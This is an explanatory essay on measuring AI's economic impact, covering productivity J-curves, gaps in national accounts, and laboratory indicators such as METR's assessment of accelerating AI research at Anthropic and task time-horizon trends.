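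That method gave a very large loss, roughly 44 percent. McElheran and colleagues think this estimate applies to plants that were undecided about adopting, not to digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted anyway. It is probably better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

The early adopters did better later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2 percent higher growth in labor productivity between 2017 and 2021. Across firms of all ages, greater AI use was associated with 0.8 percent growth in employment over four years in which employment in the sector fell 1.5 percent. But these comparisons include only firms that survived, so they overstate how well adopting AI worked for the average firm that tried it.

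So far this looks like a J-curve, but the early losses seem to have a different cause from the one in the model. McElheran and colleagues attribute them mainly to real disruption. Half-finished goods piled up, and plants bought robots and shed workers. At older plants, about half of the fall in TFP came from abandoning management practices that had worked well. If so, the decline in the official statistics was largely real, and better accounting would not have uncovered a hidden gain, because most of the gain had yet to happen.

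The two explanations can both be true, and Brynjolfsson is an author of both studies. In the 2018 draft, he and his coauthors combine the costs of disruption with hidden investment because they can't separate the two using market values. The difference matters quite a lot for an early warning, because statisticians could in principle correct for output that the accounts leave out, but not for output that firms never produced.

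The study can't show how long the losses last, because the researchers don't know when each plant adopted AI and the performance data end in 2022. It suggests that comparing AI users with non-users could miss some of the benefits. In firms with several plants, plants that didn't use AI had about 40 percent higher labor productivity if another part of the firm used it. This is also an instrumental-variable estimate, and it is also very large.

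Adoption was also still limited. A follow-up paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8 percent of plants used any AI in 2021, and far fewer used it intensively. Low adoption, the old explanation of the Solow paradox, may therefore account for much of AI's absence from the productivity statistics in those years.

### Can the theory be wrong?

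The stock-market method treats the amount by which a firm's market value exceeds its recorded assets as capital the firm has built, but some of that excess may be monopoly profit. Suppose a software company has $100 million of recorded assets and a market value of $300 million. The method would count the $200 million difference as hidden capital. But if customers stay mainly because switching is difficult, much of that $200 million comes from the company's ability to overcharge them, and no one gave up any output to create it. The model avoids this problem by assuming that firms are competitive, which is hard to defend for large technology companies.

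A bubble would have a similar effect. In the 2018 draft, separate estimates of the value of R&D for each year varied substantially and followed the general movements of the stock market. Companies surely didn't build up and lose that much know-how in step with share prices. The method would be least trustworthy during an AI investment boom, when a high share price could reflect hidden capital, expected market power or plain enthusiasm.

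The other worry is that the J-curve can fit nearly any productivity data. One can read weak growth as a sign that firms are investing, and strong growth as a sign that the investment has paid off. Syverson writes that even if measured growth stayed slow while AI was broadly adopted, this would not show that AI was having no effect. That's correct, but by the same reasoning slow growth can't be evidence of hidden gains. Even Brynjolfsson and Syverson, who helped develop the model, disagree about the present. Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that the gains had begun to arrive, while Syverson thinks it is too early to say with much precision where the economy is on the curve.

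A measure of hidden investment that doesn't depend on productivity or share prices would make the theory testable. For example, a statistical agency could ask firms how many hours their staff spend on training and on redesigning work. If those hours were rising quickly while productivity stayed flat, the J-curve would be a good explanation. If the hours were flat too, it would be much more likely that AI wasn't doing much yet.

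In 2018, Brynjolfsson and colleagues proposed a related test, under which a technology doesn't yet count as general-purpose if investment in it doesn't lead firms to build significant intangible capital. They suggested checking this by estimating how measured TFP growth varies with the gap between growth in capital and growth in investment, so the test still depends on the productivity figures.

Under the formula, hidden investment could mask one point of TFP growth a year if it were 2.5 percent of output and grew 40 points faster than capital and measured TFP combined. That is roughly one working hour in forty across the whole economy, increasing by more than 40 percent a year, and a decent survey of firms ought to detect it.

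### Would AI need as long as electricity did?

Electrification may be a poor guide to how long the delay will last. A factory owner with a multi-story building had to replace or rebuild it to get the full benefit of electric motors, whereas a company can start using an AI model in a day. If an AI system could take over a job and work from the same emails and documents as the person it replaced, the company would have little to redesign. AI might also do some of the redesigning.

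Brynjolfsson and colleagues accepted this logic in 2018, writing that general-purpose technologies would raise output immediately and measurably if firms didn't have to transform their processes to use them. So the most disruptive kind of AI, which could take over existing jobs without firms having to reorganize, could also show up fastest in the official figures.

McElheran is skeptical that AI works like this. "AI isn't plug-and-play," she told MIT Sloan, and she expects established firms to have particular trouble with it. But her evidence is about factories up to 2022, where a new system has to fit in with machinery, suppliers and the flow of materials. It doesn't establish how much an insurance office would need to reorganize, especially with much more capable AI.

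### Reading the figures in each phase

If the model is right, the same productivity figure means different things at different times. While firms are rapidly increasing their hidden investment, true growth could be noticeably higher than the official figure, so a flat figure provides little reassurance. Even a decline could reflect heavy investment, though it could equally reflect disruption or an ordinary slump. In this phase, the hours staff spend on retraining and redesign would be a better signal than output per hour.

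As hidden investment slows down, the error in measured growth passes through zero. Official growth is then about right for a while, although the measured level of productivity is still too low. No one could identify this period at the time without measuring hidden investment separately.

After that, the official figures overstate productivity growth. A jump would be real evidence that firms are benefiting from AI, but it would be a late warning because it would partly reflect work they did years earlier. It could also overstate the gain. Someone who projected the example firm's 13.7 percent forward would expect rapid growth to continue, although the firm had made only a single gain of 8 percent.

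The phases may not follow each other neatly. By the authors' 2018 estimates, official statistics had understated productivity growth for most of the time since the 1990s because firms kept increasing their investment in software. If AI keeps improving, firms may start the next redesign before finishing the last one, and official figures could understate growth for as long as that effort keeps accelerating. Syverson notes that for earlier technologies the understatement could last well over a decade.

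The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows 15 percent a year by 2030. To hide ten points of productivity growth, uncounted reorganization would have to make up about a fifth of everything the economy produced and grow by more than 50 percent a year. The J-curve could plausibly hide the first point or two of an acceleration, which is the part an early warning needs to catch, but it couldn't hide growth of 15 percent for long.

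## The case that the national accounts leave out much of what AI does

The J-curve concerns the uncounted effort of reorganizing firms, and its gains eventually reach the official figures. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) focuses on the difficulty of measuring AI's output itself. Some of that output has no price, some falls into categories too broad to show it, and some improves faster than statisticians can adjust their price indexes. Coyle and Poquiz argue that official statistics record a transformation only after long lags, because classifications, data collection and even concepts have to change first.

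They compare AI with the steam engine. Tables of what each industry buys and sells would have shown mills using more engines and making more cotton, but not the rise of the factory system. Someone would have needed to count factories and urban textile workers to see that. The analogy also shows a limit of the complaint, since a sharp rise in cotton output per worker would have been enough to warn a government that something big was happening, even if no one could explain it from the tables.

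The computer boom gives the long-lag argument some support. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, count about 13 years between Solow's 1987 remark and a consensus that information technology had contributed significantly to growth. The statistics were part of what changed. In 1996 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) adopted output measures that better reflected the shift toward computers, and in 1999 it began to count software as investment. Until then, it had treated a company's software purchases as an expense, like electricity, so a boom in them added nothing directly to GDP.

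### Where AI drops out of the figures

The most obvious gap is free services. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 ChatGPT had an estimated 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan. If a traveler who used to pay an agent $100 to plan a trip uses the free version instead, that $100 of spending disappears from the accounts and nothing replaces it, even if the plan is just as good.

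The international rules partly address this. According to the United Nations' *Chapter 22*, a draft chapter on digitalization, a free version helps to sell the paid one, so subscribers' fees cover the cost of both and the company's total measured output is about right. That's reasonable for a company whose revenue covers its costs, but less so for one that uses investors' money to give its product away at a loss.

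When firms buy AI, the national accounts include the spending but don't identify it as AI. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. The AI provider adds $25 of value and the software company adds $75, so the accounts correctly record a total of $100. But BEA's tables have no product category for AI alone, although they are detailed enough to distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking. The missing category makes it hard to attribute growth to AI, but it doesn't distort the growth figure.

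Quality improvements are a more serious problem. Statisticians calculate inflation-adjusted output by dividing spending by a price index, called a deflator. If a $100 program becomes 10 percent more useful and still costs $100, its price has fallen after adjusting for quality. If the deflator stays flat, inflation-adjusted output leaves out the gain.

*Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation* (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026) describes a case where this may already have happened. The price index for American consumer software had fallen about 5 percent a year for 25 years. From November 2025 to March 2026, it rose at an annual rate of 73 percent.

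Statisticians make no explicit quality adjustment to this index. They follow the price of an identical product over time and rely on sellers to discount the old version when a better one comes out. With subscriptions, improvements arrive continuously and no old version remains to be discounted. If a company raises its subscription price because customers are using the AI features more, the extra use shows up in the index as inflation.

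The index also includes flash drives, but BEA applies it to a spending category that excludes them. Flash drive prices had risen about 70 percent as data centers bought up memory chips, so the AI boom was lowering measured software output. Barbarino and colleagues estimate that correcting this mismatch and making one of their quality adjustments could remove well over half of the index's rise. Software had added two-thirds of a percentage point to the annual rate of core inflation (which excludes food and energy), so the accounts may have understated real growth in core consumer spending by more than a third of a point in those months.

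The accounts can also miss the productivity gain when AI makes software and designs. If a firm's programmers spend $50,000 of working time on a program that the firm will use for years, the accounts value the program at its cost and record $50,000 of investment. If AI makes the same program for $500, they record $500. Recorded output and the programmers' hours fall together, so the statistics don't show the gain in output per hour. Statisticians could correct this with a deflator that fell 99 percent, but under the international rules they generally infer the price of in-house software from the cost of its inputs, assuming that productivity either doesn't grow or grows as fast as in some related activity.

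Market prices may not help much either. Coyle and Poquiz ask whether an AI-generated song should count the same as one by Oasis, and it's hard to say what would settle the question.

Finally, the computers may be abroad. If a German insurer runs its claims through a model in an Irish data center, the fee is an Irish export and a German import. The payment is fairly easy to trace, but the provider may shift the work between servers in several countries, so it can be hard to tell where production took place. If Germany's statisticians miss a €1 million fee, they will overstate German GDP by that amount.

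### One translation job under several price indexes

A hypothetical publisher with eight workers sells $1,000 of guidebooks a year and pays $200 to a translation agency with two workers. Neither firm buys any other inputs, so the agency adds $200 of value and the publisher adds $800. Together they contribute $1,000 to GDP, or $100 per worker. Then the publisher replaces the agency with a domestic AI tool that costs $10 and needs almost no labor to run.

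If the price of the books doesn't change, eight workers now produce the same $1,000 of books that ten did. Measured output per worker correctly rises 25 percent, even if the statisticians don't know that the tool is AI or don't value it properly.

Suppose instead that competition forces the publisher to pass on the whole saving. The same books now sell for $810, and the result depends on the deflator for books:

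| Deflator for books | Change in deflator | Real output | Change in output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the price of the same books | −19% | $1,000 | +25% |
| Broad index that happens not to move | 0% | $810 | +1% |
| Also counts a 10% improvement in the books | −26% | $1,100 | +38% |

Using the broad index removes nearly the whole gain. The last row adds the assumption that AI also made the books better, by an amount that readers value at 10 percent. A deflator based only on the sticker price would leave out that improvement.

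The deflator for the AI tool, by contrast, affects which company records the gain, while total output is $1,000 either way. If statisticians treat the tool as the same translation service at a 95 percent discount, the publisher is still using $200 worth of translation at the old prices. Its real value added stays at $800, and the gain shows up at the AI company, which produces $200 worth of translation with hardly any staff. If they treat the tool as unrelated software worth $10, the gain shows up in the publisher's real value added, which rises to $990.

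When statisticians misprice the AI that firms buy, the national accounts mainly credit the productivity gain to the wrong industry, but they can miss the gain entirely if the mispriced product is one that consumers buy. For example, when a household uses a free chatbot instead of a translator, there is no later sale in which the gain could appear.

There is weak evidence that firms are making such substitutions. Highfill and Samuels found that after 2021, the contribution of purchased services to annual output growth fell by about one percentage point in the American industries that used AI most, relative to other industries and earlier trends. But most of their results outside the labor market changed when they picked those industries by AI use in 2018 instead of 2022. Their follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026), associates heavier AI use with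 lower prices for purchasers, partly because of lower labor and materials costs. If that holds up, the choice of deflator for final products will matter a lot.

### The 2025 System of National Accounts

Countries compile GDP according to an international manual called the System of National Accounts. The previous edition dates from 2008. In June 2025, the UN Economic and Social Council passed *System of National Accounts 2025*, the resolution on the new edition, without a vote.

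The new edition of the System of National Accounts classifies AI as a distinct kind of computer software and encourages countries to report it on a separate line. Strassner explains in *AI Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts* that countries could distinguish AI from other programs when this is useful for analysis. The new edition also counts data as an asset that firms produce. If a retailer spends $1 million recording how customers shop and uses the records for several years, that spending counts as investment and adds to GDP. The British accounts currently include software and databases but not raw data, according to the UK government's *Data investment in the UK, 2024*.

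The main accounts still don't count free services to households as consumption, though a country can estimate them in a supplementary table, valued at what they cost to provide. When AI software improves through use, the accounts don't record the improvement as investment. They also value firms' own data at cost, which Coyle and Poquiz consider far from perfect because better AI can make the same data more valuable.

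The United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation* records a complaint that the draft's section on AI neither mentioned nor explained AI services. The proposed response was to add the words "including artificial intelligence computing services" to a sentence about cloud computing.

The UN's *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, which Harper and Bese Goksu wrote in 2025, asks countries to adopt the new edition in 2029 or 2030. European Union members will probably start in 2029. Some countries have yet to adopt the 2008 edition, and the strategy acknowledges that timing will vary with each country's money and skills. A fast transformation could be well under way before countries adopt the new edition. When they do, they will need to recalculate earlier years, or the newly counted investment in data could look like a burst of growth.

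The United States may have some statistics sooner, because BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised in June 2026 to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. They are meant to cover production, such as data center construction and algorithm development, so they would measure how fast the AI industry was growing rather than how much its customers gained.

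### Proposals for better statistics

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to collect transaction records that show which AI services firms buy. Existing surveys mostly ask whether a firm uses AI, not how much it spends or on what. In the Census Bureau surveys that Highfill and Samuels used, the share of companies that didn't know whether they had used AI rose from 6.7 percent in 2018 to 24.6 percent in 2022. Transaction records would avoid this problem for AI that firms buy separately, but not for AI built into ordinary office software.

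They also want labor surveys to ask which tasks people do and how long they spend on them. A newspaper might replace junior reporters with AI and keep a few editors to check the copy. Official data would show fewer people in the occupation "journalists and newspaper editors", but not that the remaining jobs had changed from writing to checking. A survey of working time could show that change even if the job titles stayed the same.

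Coyle and Poquiz suggest measuring services such as health care by their outcomes. A hospital that uses AI to catch more tumors in the same number of scans has improved its service, but the number of scans doesn't reflect that. They also suggest measuring how long firms take to produce something, and using customer ratings and performance tests to adjust prices for quality.

Task times and production times look the most useful for an early warning, because they could change before a firm's sales or prices do. But a new series has no history to show how much variation is normal, which is a reason to start collecting these statistics early.

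Free services need a different approach, because someone has to assign them a value. Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to do this, including using the cost of providing the service, the price of a paid version, or experiments that ask people to choose between the service and money. If a chatbot costs $3 a month to provide, has a paid version for $20, and a typical user would want $40 to give it up for a month, its estimated value is $3, $20 or $40, depending on the method.

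Stanford's GDP-B project relies on such choice experiments. Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and their coauthors offer people money to give up a service for a set period, and sometimes enforce the deal to encourage honest answers. In their 2019 GDP-B paper, they estimated that counting the benefits of Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. But GDP-B measures something broader than output. GDP also ignores how much more people would pay for tap water than they do, so adding such benefits only for digital services overstates their importance relative to the rest of the economy.

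### Is enough missing to hide an acceleration?

As with hidden investment, measured growth can be accurate even when measured output has a large error. Suppose true output rises 3 percent, from 100 to 103, and the accounts miss a tenth of it in both years. Recorded output rises from 90 to 92.7, which is also 3 percent. If the missing share grows from 10 to 11 percent, recorded output reaches only 91.7 and measured growth drops to 1.9 percent. If the share shrinks to 9 percent, measured growth is 4.1 percent. Measured growth would therefore fail to show an acceleration only if the missing share grew faster than before.

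Economists had this argument about the internet when American productivity growth slowed after 2004, just as smartphones and free online services spread. Some people suspected that the slowdown was a measurement error. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined this in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016). They agreed that official price indexes missed a lot of improvement in computer hardware. But the United States made more of its own hardware from 1995 to 2004, so the error had held down measured growth more in those years than it did later. Correcting it made the slowdown in labor productivity slightly larger.

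They accepted that people gained from free searches and social media, but mostly by making better use of their own time, which lies outside market production. Even if counted, those gains were too small to make up for the slowdown.

Chad Syverson reached a similar conclusion in 2017, in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*. He calculated that American output would have been about $3 trillion a year higher if productivity growth hadn't slowed. Published estimates of the internet's value to consumers fell far short of that. Productivity had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the size of the slowdown was unrelated to how much digital technology they used or produced. If uncounted digital output explained even a modest part of the missing output, digital industries would have to have grown several times as fast as official figures show, which he found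 implausible.

This last argument is harder to apply to AI, because some estimates of AI's growth are far larger than that. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that spending on AI computing grew more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output adjusted for quality grew more than 2,000 percent a year. Their policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026) estimates that the AI sector contributed about $250 billion to GDP in 2025, and that this contribution was growing roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjustment for quality.

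Growth that fast can make the GDP calculation very sensitive to which year's prices are used. Suppose an AI sector goes from 0.4 to 0.8 percent of GDP while its quality-adjusted output grows 2,600 percent. At the first year's prices, this growth adds about 10 percent to GDP (0.4 × 26). At the second year's prices, it adds less than 1 percent, because a unit of AI has become so cheap. BEA's usual method, which averages the two, would give about 5 percent.

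The estimate doesn't show that the official figures are missing several points of growth. Other firms buy and use much of AI's output, and as with the translation tool, mispricing it moves gains between industries without changing the total. The estimate also reflects more data centers, better chips and more efficient algorithms, and Nordhaus's computing example showed that gains like these needn't raise productivity growth much. The estimate would matter more for GDP if households bought most AI directly, or if statisticians also misjudged the prices of the things firms made with it.

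BEA's own economists have estimated how much free services matter. BEA's *Estimating the Impact of "Free" AI Services on Growth and Productivity* summarizes work by Jon Samuels, Rachel Soloveichik and Leonard Nakamura, who treat free content, including AI, as barter between its producers and its users. They leave out anything that the accounts already include. The effect on annual growth was:

| Period | Added to GDP growth |
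|---|---|
| 1929–1995 | 0.04 points |
| 1995–2022 | 0.09 points |
| 2022–2025 | 0.22 points |

They attribute the latest increase mainly to AI. After 2022, the official figures therefore missed about 0.13 points more growth per year than in the previous period. The understatement of productivity growth rose by 0.10 points, from 0.08 to 0.18. The error did change in the direction that Coyle and Poquiz would expect, but the change is much smaller than an ordinary revision to a quarterly figure.

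The same work values free content from firms at $1,489 billion in 2025, or about 5 percent of GDP, so a large error in the level of GDP has come with a small error in its growth. For growth of 15 percent to be measured as 5 percent, the accounts would have to omit another 9 percent of the economy each year.

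## The case for watching AI laboratories instead of the economy

People who would rather watch the companies that build AI worry that even perfect national accounts would miss the important change if it hadn't reached the economy yet. AI research consists largely of writing code, running experiments and deciding what to try next, and AI systems now do much of the coding. If they speed up the research, the next model will arrive sooner, and it may be better at speeding up work on the one after it. Much of the evidence on this question comes from staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months.

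Not everyone expects such a loop. According to *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation is coming, perhaps with a rapid acceleration. Others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### From a faster laboratory to a productivity figure

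If research at one leading company doubles in speed on 1 October 2026, the first productivity figure to cover October will come out four months later, on 4 February 2027.

The February figure probably won't show it either. The company is still selling its old models, and the national accounts value its own research mostly at cost, as they do in-house software. If the company spends $2 billion on research in both the third and fourth quarters, the accounts record the same investment in each, even though the fourth quarter's spending bought twice as much progress.

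Suppose the company starts selling a better model on 1 April 2027. The first productivity figure for April to June would come out in early August, ten months after research sped up. By then the company would have made as much progress as it used to make in twenty months. If customers use the model for 5 percent of the economy's working hours and get 10 percent more done in those hours, output per hour rises 0.5 percent. Spread over a year, that adds half a percentage point to growth, which is well within the usual revisions to a quarterly figure.

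The example favours watching laboratories because it assumes that someone outside the company knows about the speed-up when it happens. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns an acceleration that began around October 2025 at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026, about thirteen months after the acceleration began.

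### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and the computing power used to train models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

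Most of the public evidence comes from one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

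Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

Unreleased models make a big difference to the estimate. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees got access, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) So someone who watched only product launches could reasonably have missed the acceleration.

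The cause is harder to establish than the speed. METR's rough guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a larger role in late 2025. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

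Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR takes no payment from the companies, so its judgment deserves some weight, but readers who want to go beyond that judgment have only an index and a wide range of estimates.

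### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23 percent in March. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Success rates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

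If a researcher hands over ten three-hour tasks, agents at the March rate finish 2.3 and save about seven hours. At the October rate, they finish 4.6 and save about fourteen hours, minus the time it takes to check their work. That's a big help, but it doesn't mean research goes twice as fast.

The comparison also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. The improvement is larger than it looks if they gave the agents harder work in October than in March, and smaller if they had learned to hand over only what agents do well. Repeating the same set of tasks every few months would remove this uncertainty.

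OpenAI also says its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In September the company reported 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Both figures measure inputs, which could grow quickly while useful research grew slowly.

Counts of finished code come a little closer to measuring output. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a July analysis, METR (2026) found that each of several standard economic models implied at least a doubling of a researcher's effective output. But this estimate assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and AI can easily write more lines than a job needs.

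By contrast, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

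A few weeks later, The News International reported in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. His claim is hard to reconcile with the October finding, but both could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, AI could contribute a great deal and only keep progress at its usual pace. A remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, so the better-supported conclusion is that Google had no clear counterpart to Anthropic's acceleration as of October.

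### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known public measure of AI's abilities doesn't depend on what the companies disclose. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR proposed the 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, roughly of this form:

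*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^b)*

The number *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If the horizon is 40 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has a 50 percent chance of success on a 40-hour task, 80 percent on a 10-hour task and 20 percent on a 160-hour task. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

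The original data showed the horizon, the length of task a model can finish measured by how long it takes a person, doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3 times at the earlier pace. If the faster pace held, a 40-hour horizon would reach roughly 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by late 2027.

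The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks have been the weakest part of the data. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. The November update added much longer tasks.

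Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't raise difficulty by the same amount each time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly rises between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A burst of growth in the horizon could be partly due to models reaching a range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

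People often object that these tasks are tidier than real work, and METR agrees. The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to write down. A 2-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. When METR judged the AI's work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, performance dropped substantially.

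The objection has less force for AI research than for most work. Much of the research is programming, and a computer can check whether code runs or a model's score improves. Choosing what to research is an exception, and the November update has some evidence of this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can do a week of programming but can't tell which projects are worth that time, human researchers will still limit the pace of research.

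### Limits on faster research

A laboratory also needs computers to test its ideas. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses this to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If compute still contributes 1, algorithms must contribute 3 to double the total to 4, so progress in algorithms must triple. Cotra puts the likely range at 2.5 to 3 times, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for doubt about the size and cause of the speed-up.

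Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work if computing power doesn't change. Tripling progress takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra then raises the estimate because the easiest ideas are found first, and arrives at about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

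The result depends heavily on how well extra work can make up for a shortage of computers. This is the elasticity of substitution again, now between researchers and experiments. With the same computing power throughout and equal weights on the two inputs:

| Researchers' work speeds up by | Algorithms improve faster by, if elasticity is 1 | If elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |
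| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 2.0 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labor could at most double the rate of progress in algorithms, which would stop an explosion in research early. If algorithms at Anthropic really are improving three times as fast without a matching increase in experiments, the limit can't be that tight. But METR's estimate is too uncertain to rule out such a limit, and Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

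The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, changed its forecasts in response to the acceleration. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) reports that all the contributors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately and substantially slowed. Before the update, even the contributor who expected it soonest gave only a 50 percent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The contributors now give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

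Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. One laboratory is a narrow basis for their conclusion, particularly since the published range starts at 1.1 and Google reported no speed-up in October. However, no productivity figure could have prompted such a change of mind in November, and the forecast can be tested within about a year.

### Would the economy follow?

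An AI laboratory could make enormous progress without transforming the economy. New drugs need trials, factories need equipment, and firms need time to reorganize. As Nordhaus argued about computing, cheaper information adds little to growth if labor, energy and materials remain scarce.

People who favor watching the laboratories can accept this, because the slower the economic effects, the more notice a signal inside the laboratories gives. But they could raise the alarm and then wait decades for a transformation, or never see one. It helps to separate faster AI progress from wider change, as METR did in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). METR asked forecasters about a tripling of the pace of AI progress and used unprecedented increases in global energy consumption as one sign of wider change.

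AI companies' revenue is a measure somewhere between laboratory results and GDP. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. Unlike a test score, revenue shows that customers find the models worth paying for, but it doesn't capture what an unreleased model is doing inside a company.

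### Making the measurements usable

Companies have some reason to choose their words carefully. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, though it agrees that their catastrophic risks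 were low. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

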